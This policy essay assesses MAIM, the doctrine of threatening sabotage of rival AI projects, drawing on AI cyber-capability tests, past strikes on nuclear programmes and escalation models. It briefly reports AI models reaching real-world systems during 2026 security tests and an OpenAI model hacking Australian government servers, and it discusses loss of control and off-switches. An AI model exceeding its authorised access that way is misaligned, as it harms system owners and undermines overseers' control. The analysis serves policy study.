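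The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking, which a state with its own model could also do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A leading AI company would have people and software looking for intruders. The test also measured whether a model could break into the network, while a saboteur would then have to do lasting damage.

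Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of "hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". Still, capabilities are improving very fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's estimate three months earlier was a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year.

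### Cheaper attack and better defence

A price of $168 matters less to a great power than to others. In a 2017 article, Rebecca Slayton calculated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, but that each side probably valued what was at stake about a hundred times more than the money. China would not need a low price to attack an American project that it saw as a mortal threat. Cheap attacks do make constant small intrusions more attractive, as cyber persistence theory would predict, and they allow more states and groups to attack. AISI found that open-weight models, which lagged the frontier in cyber tasks by six to ten months in 2025, had since narrowed the gap. A larger number of capable attackers makes it harder for a victim to know who is threatening it.

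AI can also cause incidents that no government ordered. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. If one of them had reached a Chinese AI developer's systems, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for the first rung of MAIM's escalation ladder.

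Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI is unsettled. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that attackers do, because an attack either works or doesn't, and automated tools learn well from such clear signals. Defenders rarely know for certain that they have succeeded, and a hasty repair can break the system it was meant to protect. This problem would be acute for AI developers if they had to change software during an expensive training run.

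Defenders, meanwhile, are repairing flaws at a record pace. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin 2026). Attacks had not yet risen to match, but three weeks later the agency reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, none of which exploited new kinds of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin 2026).

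Faster repair especially weakens a standing threat of sabotage. A state can't stockpile ways into a rival's data centre if AI keeps finding and closing them. It would have to rely on finding new ones when needed, and the rival couldn't check in advance that it would be able to. Faster recovery also limits what a break-in achieves. Even if a state's AI model could break in every time, a strike wouldn't be worthwhile if the developer could resume training within weeks.

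The relative strength of the two rivals matters more than whether cyber operations favour attack or defence in general. The state with the leading AI project will usually have the best AI for protecting it, including unreleased models. Its lead in defence would probably grow during an intelligence recursion, just when its rival most wanted to interfere. A rival that expected this would have reason to act early, while its hackers could still get in.

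## Attacks on nuclear programmes as precedents

If hacking failed, a state that feared a rival's AI project could attack it with commandos or bombs. States have used both against nuclear programmes, and those attacks are the closest precedents for the sabotage threatened under MAIM.

### Who attacks whom

After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps began to collect every known attack on a nuclear facility since 1941 and every known case in which a state seriously considered an attack but held back. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they found that Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were the only attacks in peacetime. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks on states without nuclear weapons and describes about ten pairs of countries in which one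 considered attacking the other but didn't. In the 1980s, for example, India's prime minister approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute.

The best predictors of an attack are a history of violent conflict between the two states and an authoritarian government in the target state. Every non-nuclear state on Fuhrmann's list of targets was undemocratic, even though democracies such as Britain, France and India also built the bomb. Attackers also consider whether they can destroy the programme and what consequences they would face.

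The United States and China fought each other in Korea, so they meet the first condition, past military conflict. The second condition, an autocratic target, gives more precedent for an American attack on a Chinese project than for Delaney's scenario, in which China attacks an American one. But there were also plans to attack a democracy's reactor, when Egypt prepared to destroy Israel's Dimona in 1967.

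Among 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007, the peacetime raids caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were. Attackers gained most when they struck long before the danger was imminent, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. Abecassis objected that a saboteur who waited for an intelligence recursion would be striking late.

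Horschig's *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye* describes a newer dataset of attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023, in which assassination is the most common method, followed by air strikes and sabotage. MAIM's escalation ladder doesn't mention killing researchers, but a state that wanted to slow an AI project might consider it.

The four programmes below fared very differently. China appears twice because two rivals considered attacking it.

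| Target | Did threats alone produce restraint? | Delay | Retaliation | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | No | Disputed, from none to 15 years | None for a decade | Hid and expanded its programme |
| China, 1963–64 | No open threat | None | No attack to answer | Tested a bomb |
| China, 1969 | It agreed to border talks but kept its programme | None | No attack to answer | Went on testing |
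| Syria, 2007 | No open threat | Apparently lasting | None | Cleared the site |
| Iran, 2025 | Perhaps partly | Disputed, from months to two years | Missiles at Israel and an American base | Shut out inspectors and built underground |

### Iraq after Osirak

Israel tried covert action before it bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that Israeli agents blew up a French production plant near Toulouse in April 1979, damaging the cores of two reactors bound for Iraq. They may also have murdered three engineers. Iranian planes slightly damaged the Iraqi site in September 1980. Iraq continued its nuclear programme, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes.

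Estimates of how dangerous the reactor was differ widely. The CIA thought it could make about 1 kg of plutonium a year, the Iraqis 2 kg, the French 4 kg and the Israelis 8 kg. The most compact bomb needs about 5 kg, so on these figures Iraq would have needed between just under eight months and five years per bomb. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely, even if Iraq evaded every inspection. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would also have had to move highly radioactive rods some 1,200 times, with French technicians on site every day. France could have responded by cutting off the fuel.

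After the raid, Saddam Hussein freed Iraq's leading nuclear physicist from detention and put him to work secretly on a nuclear weapon. Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to Reiter. It switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, and the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

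Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to argue that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor started a covert weapons programme and forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability a decade later. Reiter thinks Iraq already wanted a bomb in the 1970s, but part of his evidence comes from a defector whose honesty other witnesses dispute. Both agree that Iraq tried harder to get a bomb after the raid.

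The best counterargument, which Reiter attributes to Jeremy Tamsett, is that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991 because enriching uranium proved so difficult. That is true, but David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. The Gulf War, which Iraq brought on by invading Kuwait, interrupted the programme before then. The raid may well have delayed an Iraqi bomb, but its reputation rests partly on a war that Israel could not have foreseen.

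A strike can therefore backfire even if it destroys its target. Suppose a project has five years of work left and an attack adds three. If the victim then doubles its effort, it finishes in four years, a year earlier than it would have without the attack. This danger is probably smaller in an AI race because the leading developers are already spending huge sums, whereas Iraq began with 400 scientists. But an attack might persuade a government to take over a project it had left to private companies.

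Iraq was in no position to hit back in 1981. *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action* points out that Iraq was at war with Iran. Iraq eventually fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but they missed.

### Two plans to attack China

According to Fuhrmann, Kennedy's officials considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs to mainland China to stop it from building a nuclear bomb, and even using tactical nuclear weapons against its nuclear plants. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask Khrushchev whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

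Opinion in Washington then moved against an attack. In 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not much change the military balance, and that a strike would hurt the United States politically and might only delay the programme. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than start an unprovoked attack. China tested one the next month. The United States had never made a clear public threat, so it is unclear from this case whether one would have worked. But the case suggests that a state may fear a rival's technology for years and then decide to tolerate it.

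By 1969 China had nuclear weapons, though far fewer than the Soviet Union. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border that March, Soviet officials hinted at a strike on China's nuclear facilities. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. China's leaders were frightened enough to leave Beijing in October, and they agreed to negotiate over the border.

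This is the closest precedent for MAIM, since the threat alone changed the behaviour of a nuclear-armed state. But China agreed only to talks. It carried out two nuclear tests in late September, between the first high-level meeting and the start of formal negotiations. It was also building a plutonium reactor inside a mountain near Chongqing. A threat that can make a rival negotiate may be far too weak to make it give up a programme it considers vital.

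Each would-be attacker also sounded out the other superpower first, and neither got the encouragement it wanted. If the United States and China are the rivals, no third country of comparable power exists whose disapproval might restrain them.

### Why Syria stayed quiet

Israel's raid on Syria in September 2007 was the most successful of these attacks. It destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush refused, expecting "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. But few leaders condemned Israel, and Syria did not retaliate. Syria bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have built another reactor.

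Secrecy seems to have helped. Israel didn't publicly admit to the raid until 2018, so the Syrian government, which denied having had a reactor, could avoid a humiliating choice between war and surrender. Israel also made no threat in advance, since a warning would have given Syria time to move equipment or strengthen its air defences. This meant, however, that Syria had no demand it could obey to avoid the attack.

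Syria also depended on foreign help and had a single vital site. Braut-Hegghammer suggests in a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that attacks are most likely to discourage states whose programmes are just beginning. States that have mastered the technology may speed up, and those halfway there may respond either way. The leading American and Chinese AI developers are at the advanced stage, where an attack is most likely to backfire if this hypothesis is right.

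### Iran from June 2025 to late 2026

Israeli and American leaders threatened for many years to attack Iran's nuclear programme. Iran still enriched uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, but did not build a bomb. American intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had halted an organised weapons effort in 2003 under international pressure. If fear of attack contributed to this restraint, the threats limited the programme without ending it.

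In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme less likely than press coverage suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had no history of open war. The two countries then exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving notice, a few at an American base in Qatar. The fighting lasted 12 days before a ceasefire.

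Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon soon claimed up to two years. The lower estimate now looks too low for the known plants. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reports that satellite images from mid-2026 showed no restoration at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan.

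But nobody outside Iran can be sure what else survived. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) cites a UN estimate that Iran had more than 970 pounds (440 kg) of 60% enriched uranium. Iran has not told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, what happened to that uranium. The agency also can't locate a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

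Inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites by November 2025, according to the IAEA (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In the quarter before the IAEA's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant.

Meanwhile Iran has been building, though not always for a clear purpose:

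- Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried nuclear site near Natanz, saw more construction in 2026 than ever before, as Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found.
- At Taleghan 2, which analysts link to past weapons research, Iran is adding heavier blast protection after at least two Israeli attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site*. Crissy (2026), in *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site*, reports that work there continued despite Iran's commitment to freeze its programme during talks with Washington.
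- A new tunnel complex near Behjatabad might be a missile base, according to an analyst whom Cook interviewed.

Attacks have considerably delayed Iran's known enrichment work, but they have also made the rest of the programme much harder to monitor. A saboteur of AI projects would face the same trade-off, and model weights are even easier than uranium to save from an attack.

### Drones over data centres

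The 2026 war also included strikes on commercial data centres. On 1 March drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone in Bahrain landed close enough to a third facility to damage it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. The strikes impaired two of the three separate zones in its Emirati region, where key services were designed to survive the loss of only one. The company warned that recovery would be prolonged and urged customers to move their work to other regions.

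The facilities sold ordinary cloud computing, so the damage is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a frontier AI project. A bank can run its website from another country. However, a developer using a vast number of chips in one place to train a model would still have saved copies of the model, but might have no comparable site where it could continue training.

Power supplies are vulnerable too. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the Emirates on 17 May, and that the plant then needed diesel generators for backup. Such attacks require much less military power than great powers have. But they took place during a war, so we can't infer from them how the United States would respond if China bombed an American data centre in peacetime.

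### From weak targets to nuclear-armed equals

Israel could attack Iraq and Syria at little risk because neither could do it much harm, whereas MAIM concerns states that can destroy each other. No state has carried out a major attack on the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed great power. The United States held back from attacking China's programme before China had a bomb, and the Soviet Union held back when China had only a few. China now has hundreds of warheads, so American planners have much more reason for caution today, and Chinese planners have even more.

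The stakes might be higher with AI, though. American officials in 1964 decided they could tolerate a Chinese bomb, whereas Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister who ordered the Osirak raid, said that inaction would have led to another Holocaust. If Chinese leaders came to see an American superintelligence the way Begin saw an Iraqi bomb, they might run risks that earlier governments refused. History can't settle this, because the states that struck in peacetime were intensely afraid and had weak targets, which leaves no precedent for a frightened state facing an equal.

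The record may also understate the effect of threats, because it leaves out any government that decided against a weapons programme for fear of attack. In 1994 the United States considered striking North Korea's reactor, and North Korea then agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. But it got fuel oil and a promise of new reactors in return, so the threat was not the only reason it agreed.

Precedents can also change what states consider acceptable. The Soufan Center (2025) warned that the American strikes on Iran might help nuclear-armed powers justify preventive attacks on other states, including ones that already have nuclear weapons. This could make a threat to bomb a data centre somewhat more credible. But the precedent would not reduce the risk of retaliation, which deterred American and Soviet leaders from attacking China when it was far weaker than it is now.

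## Whether sabotage threats make war more likely, and the alternatives

Past attacks on nuclear programmes do not show whether a declared policy of threatening a great power's AI projects would keep the peace. MAIM could lead to war in at least five ways: a strike based on faulty intelligence, a rush to strike before a rival protects its project, damage to other systems in the same data centres, retaliation outside the AI sector, and preventive war by a state that cannot compete in AI. Critics raised most of these dangers, but MAIM's proponents acknowledge some of them.

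### Acting on a false alarm

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr worry most about misperception. In an essay that Mazarr quotes, they argue that nobody could tell when a rival's AI was about to become dangerous, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what they fear would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Even a careful government would probably act on a false alarm if it received enough of them. If officials catch 95% of false reports before anyone acts on them, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 false reports will lead to a strike. If they catch 99%, the chance is still 18%. A government that has publicly promised to act on such reports will also find it harder to wait while analysts check them.

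In the spring of 2026, a false report brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. CNN broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to that article, the report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), published by The Intercept, recounts that an analyst at US Special Operations Command produced the report with a large language model. The analyst used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, then used AI to write up the result. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) adds that CNN could not establish whether the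 chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

Armed US personnel were preparing to board a Chinese ship and military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The military called off the operation after officials found that a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN never learned what the ship was carrying.

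All these accounts rely on CNN's four anonymous sources, so they don't independently confirm one another. They also differ on who caught the mistake; The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst. One source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is a guess about what would have followed. In 1993 the United States wrongly suspected another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and there was no fighting. But China had agreed to that inspection, whereas the 2026 plan was for an armed boarding during a war.

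The incident shows that one analyst's error can set forces in motion before anyone checks it, though it did not involve sabotage of an AI project. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in their information, and recommends examining conventional sensors and intelligence systems as well as nuclear ones. A boarding party would have discovered the mistake by looking at the cargo, whereas a missile strike on a harmless data centre would destroy much of the evidence that it was harmless.

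### The rush before a project is protected

A threatener that can strike at any time can safely wait for better information, but not if its rival starts to harden the project against attack. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 50% chance that the project is a bid for dominance. It will know for certain in a year, and the project cannot succeed before then. With the payoffs used earlier, hitting a real bid adds 15 to the threatener's payoff, hitting a harmless project adds nothing, and a 1% risk of war subtracts 5.

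Striking now is worth 0.5 × 15 − 5, or 2.5. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (15 − 5), or 5, because the threatener then strikes only if the bid is real. The threatener should wait. But if the rival will have hardened the project within the year, a later strike gains only 6, and waiting is worth 0.5 × (6 − 5), or 0.5. In that case the threatener should strike now, as it should whenever it puts the chance of a real bid above about 36%.

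MAIM's proponents recognise this danger, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a related danger, that a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

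The threat of sabotage makes the rush more likely because it gives the racer a reason to seek protection. Even without that threat, a developer would want some protection from thieves and terrorists, and a nervous rival might misread that protection.

### Hitting more than the project

A strike might also damage systems that the attacker did not mean to hit. *Clouds of war*, published by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains that armed forces increasingly rely on commercial cloud companies, the only firms able to handle so much data, and that the same data centres serve civilians. An attacker that cut the power to stop a training run might also shut down a hospital's records system or an army's logistics.

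Losing a military system would be particularly alarming in a crisis. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), an article on the law of war, cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped American forces identify and rank roughly 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. If such a system suddenly failed, its owner might conclude that an enemy had disabled it to prepare for a larger attack.

ICT4Peace argues that a commercial data centre supporting military AI may sometimes be a lawful target, though an attacker must take precautions and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Those rules govern attacks during a war and would not entitle China to start one. Governments also have little experience of how victims interpret such attacks. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 were believed to be the first direct military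 attack on a large American cloud company.

Wildeford and Delaney list more specialised AI infrastructure among the ways to make MAIM work. Putting training in separate buildings would make it easier to attack without hitting anything else. But companies would lose the flexibility of using the same chips for research and for customers, and the buildings would be an obvious target.

### Retaliation and the argument over who attacked whom

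Even a precise strike could lead to a wider war if the victim retaliated outside the AI sector. Wildeford and Delaney raise the possibility of a nuclear response to a cyberattack, and they think a missile attack on a data centre would probably be even more dangerous.

The victim would probably also feel entitled to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently treat training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. They expect opinion to shift toward this view as officials come to understand the technology. Until it does, a saboteur might think it had defended itself while its victim thought it had suffered an unprovoked attack, and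 each might expect the other to back down.

An attack that no government ordered could start the same argument. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers, according to The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026). Australia is an American ally and had no reason to suspect a hostile policy. If the servers had been Chinese, and China's government had been told to read cyberattacks as steps on an escalation ladder, it might have suspected that the intrusion was a deliberate signal.

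### States that cannot compete

A state with a weak AI industry might prefer war to waiting for a rival to dominate it. Hendrycks and Khoja name Russia as a country that might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists preventive war among the main dangers of a race and calls it especially plausible if the leader can't commit to not using AI for domination.

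This danger counts partly in MAIM's favour. As long as American and Chinese projects remain vulnerable, a frightened Russia can try sabotage instead of war. Hardening the projects would remove that option. But sabotage only delays the projects, which is of limited use to a state with no prospect of catching up.

Confidence in its own nuclear weapons might reassure such a state more. Like Fearon, Delaney doubts that AI could disable a whole arsenal, even with speculative methods such as tiny drones that block missile launchers with small explosions. A government that shared this doubt would have less reason to start a war over somebody else's AI, whether or not it could sabotage the project.

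### Whether the race or the doctrine is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics have mostly described the dangers of racing to superintelligence, not of MAIM. They argue that poor intelligence, sudden breakthroughs and frightened weak states would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Spies and military hackers already have the job of watching rivals and preparing ways to disrupt them, even when the stakes are low. In their view, MAIM only organizes this behavior through escalation ladders, talks about red lines, and inspections.

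The AI race itself gives rivals motives for sabotage, but a declared policy of sabotage can make the danger worse. A leader who has threatened to strike loses face by holding back. And once states have agreed to leave their AI projects exposed, any later attempt to protect one looks more suspicious.

Comparing three scenarios helps show where MAIM's supporters and critics disagree. In an undeclared race, the great powers compete without announcing a policy on sabotage. Under MAIM, they openly threaten sabotage and try to regulate it. Under negotiated restraint, they agree not to bid for dominance and check that the others comply. In each scenario, the risk of war is the chance of a strike multiplied by the chance that a strike leads to war. A strike may follow a real bid for dominance or a false alarm. The figures below are invented, and MAIM has two rows, one for what its supporters expect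 and one for what its critics expect.

| World | Chance of a bid | Strike if there is a bid | Strike if there is none | Strike leads to war | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared race | 60% | 40% | 5% | 15% | 3.9% |
| MAIM, as supporters expect | 30% | 70% | 10% | 8% | 2.2% |
| MAIM, as critics expect | 55% | 70% | 20% | 15% | 7.1% |
| Negotiated restraint | 10% | 70% | 5% | 15% | 1.7% |

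On the supporters' figures, MAIM halves the chance of a bid, but sabotage is still slightly more common than in the undeclared race (28% compared with 26%) because rivals are more willing to strike. The risk of war falls only because each strike is less likely to escalate. If the chance of escalation stayed at 15%, the risk of war under MAIM would be 4.2%, slightly higher than with no doctrine. For deterrence alone to offset rivals' greater willingness to strike, MAIM would have to cut the chance of a bid to about 27%.

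Much therefore depends on whether states can have the calming measures without the threats. If clear communication and remote data centres reduced the chance of escalation in an undeclared race to 8%, the risk of war would be 2.1%, about the same as under MAIM. There would still be half as many bids under MAIM, which matters to anyone who fears losing control of the technology. Hendrycks and Khoja would also answer that states won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that deterrence supplies one. This is plausible for inspections, which expose valuable secrets, but less convincing for communication, since a rogue AI was reason enough for the former officials and other experts in RAND's crisis exercises to want a private channel to Beijing.

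Negotiated restraint looks safest in the table, but governments have to achieve it first. If failed talks would leave the powers in an undeclared race, talks need a 76% chance of success to do as well as MAIM does on its supporters' figures. On the critics' figures, any chance of success makes talks the better choice. The two approaches also overlap. The restraint row is based on the assumption that rivals will probably sabotage a cheat, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states would not accept a halt without a way to detect and stop violations.

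Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why such an agreement would be hard to verify. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities, but military and civilian AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would have to examine both military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets. The cartel could reduce the danger from shared data centres, but it would do less about an intelligence recursion, which could happen in a commercial laboratory without being a military project.

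Slowing AI down also prolongs the uncertainty before AGI arrives. In another chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty is the greatest danger, because states can easily misjudge each other, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. If each year of uncertainty carried a 5% chance of a strike on a false alarm, the chance of at least one such strike would be 23% over five years and 40% over ten. Brundage disagrees, because haste leads developers to neglect safety and security. Inspections could lower the yearly risk during a negotiated slowdown, but a slowdown maintained only by threats would prolong the time when all sides were ready to strike.

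*Against racing to AGI* falls between the two camps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation and cautiously support "carefully crafted" deterrence, but they consider deterrence dangerously unstable if only missile strikes still work. If a missile strike had a 50% chance of leading to war, the chance of a strike would have to fall below 8% for the risk of war to be no higher than in the undeclared race. This might be achievable if threats of missile attack seldom failed, but each failure would be far more dangerous.

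### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr rejects the idea of a sudden bid for dominance that makes MAIM seem necessary. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with some fields advancing long before others. Biology and strategic decisions, for example, may be too complex for even a very intelligent system to master quickly. New discoveries also need testing and new products need factories, so a lead in AI would take years to become a lead in power. If he is right, there is no single moment when an attack would save a rival from defeat.

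He expects smaller and more numerous dangers, such as a terrorist making a pathogen with AI, an attack on critical infrastructure, or a model causing harm by itself. Bombing a rival's data centres would not help with most of these.

His strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and its ability to trace attacks. It would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disable by dispersing and defending data centres, protecting infrastructure, and practising how to operate when systems fail.

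Mazarr draws a different lesson from the Cold War than MAIM's supporters do. He argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made attacking first pointless. MAIM instead makes the threat to attack first a permanent policy. He wants the United States to keep a wide range of ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

Mazarr's plan is not fully consistent, because it recommends public assurances and transparency but also hiding parts of the AI industry. A rival may also regard continued investment as racing, whatever its purpose. The plan depends heavily on gradual progress, and Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change everything. He expected the first serious incidents within months of writing, and the unauthorised actions of AI models in the summer of 2026 partly support that prediction. METR's finding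 that the pace of research doubled at Anthropic is harder to interpret, because the increase came through many steps but could still produce a large lead.

### Protection, threats and reassurance

Mueller thinks governments have more choice in how to avert an attack on AI development, and he describes three kinds of measures. Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, threats of retaliation increase the harm the attacker can expect, and reassurance makes holding back more attractive.

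Protection and reassurance both make a strike less worthwhile. In the earlier examples, the highest risk of war that the threatener should accept was 3%. Each measure alone lowered that limit to 1.2%, and together they would lower it to about 0.5%. Threats of retaliation don't change the limit, but they raise the risk of war that the threatener expects.

The three can also undermine each other. Hiding a project protects it but may frighten the rival. If secrecy provided the same protection but raised the rival's estimate of its chance of being dominated from 30% to 75%, a strike would be as tempting as before. A smaller increase would still cancel part of the benefit. Mueller's scheme is therefore most useful as a warning against choosing protective measures without considering how the rival will see them.

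### Riding out a rival's success

Frelinger and Mueller go further in separating safety from the outcome of the race. Their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, is meant to keep the United States out of disaster however AI develops and to preserve as many choices as possible for later leaders, not to win the race or slow it down. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, instead of launching missiles on the first warning.

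The strategy has two main elements. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. It would also develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, so that it could survive even if the adversary got ahead.

Countermeasures would reduce America's temptation to strike. Suppose American leaders think a Chinese project has a 30% chance of letting China dominate them, and countermeasures cut that chance to 10%. With the same payoffs as before, the gain from sabotaging the project falls from 15 to 5, and the highest risk of war they should accept falls from 3% to 1%. Leaders who don't expect to lose everything can also wait while analysts check an alarming report.

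The effect on China is less certain. Countermeasures do China no harm if they protect the United States without making it more threatening. But if the United States can already counter every new Chinese weapon, it may look close to dominance. Rideout also offers little protection from a loss of control, since it does not try to limit how fast anyone builds dangerous systems.

Resilience helps even if nobody attempts sabotage. RAND has published an argument that firms or countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they are better at managing risks and recovering from failures. Their advantage would grow as AI accidents became more severe and spread more easily through supply chains and infrastructure.

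### Vulnerable or resilient

A government cannot fully follow both MAIM and these alternatives, because MAIM requires states to leave the leading AI projects open to sabotage, while resilience makes those projects hard to disable.

The best argument for keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage is that it lets a rival wait. If China knows that it can still stop an American project next month, it doesn't have to attack today because of a rumour. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a secretive, heavily hardened race would invite panic. Vulnerability also lets outsiders interrupt recursive AI self-improvement that its owner no longer controls, and none of the resilience proposals has a good substitute for that. A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay describes the aim as preserving this vulnerability even as the technology makes projects easier to hide and protect.

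The best case for resilience is that it depends less on each side judging the other correctly. A state that can absorb an attack doesn't have to guess whether its rival is about to strike, and a rival that expects an attack to fail has little reason to try. The same defences work against terrorists, criminals and runaway AI systems, which an agreement between great powers would not restrain. Resilience is also easier for a democracy to adopt, because few leaders could tell voters that they had deliberately left the country's most valuable technology open to Chinese attack.

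The dispute is only over the few sites where developers train the most advanced models. Protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems makes a country safer without shielding its leading AI project from sabotage. It may even support MAIM, since a state that is sure of keeping its nuclear deterrent has less reason to panic about a rival's progress.

Even there, the speed of change matters. In the earlier example, a threatener facing rapid hardening should strike if it thinks a real bid is more than 36% likely. If a year of gradual hardening reduced the gain from a strike only from 15 to 14, the threshold would be 83%, so the threatener could usually wait. A slow and openly explained programme is therefore much less provocative than a sudden move underground.

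Even if protection were gradual, outsiders would have fewer and fewer ways to stop a project that had gone wrong. With the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, a project could be hard to destroy without consent but easy to halt under an agreement. Each government would then have to be confident that the other's switch would work in an emergency and that the other had no second project without one.
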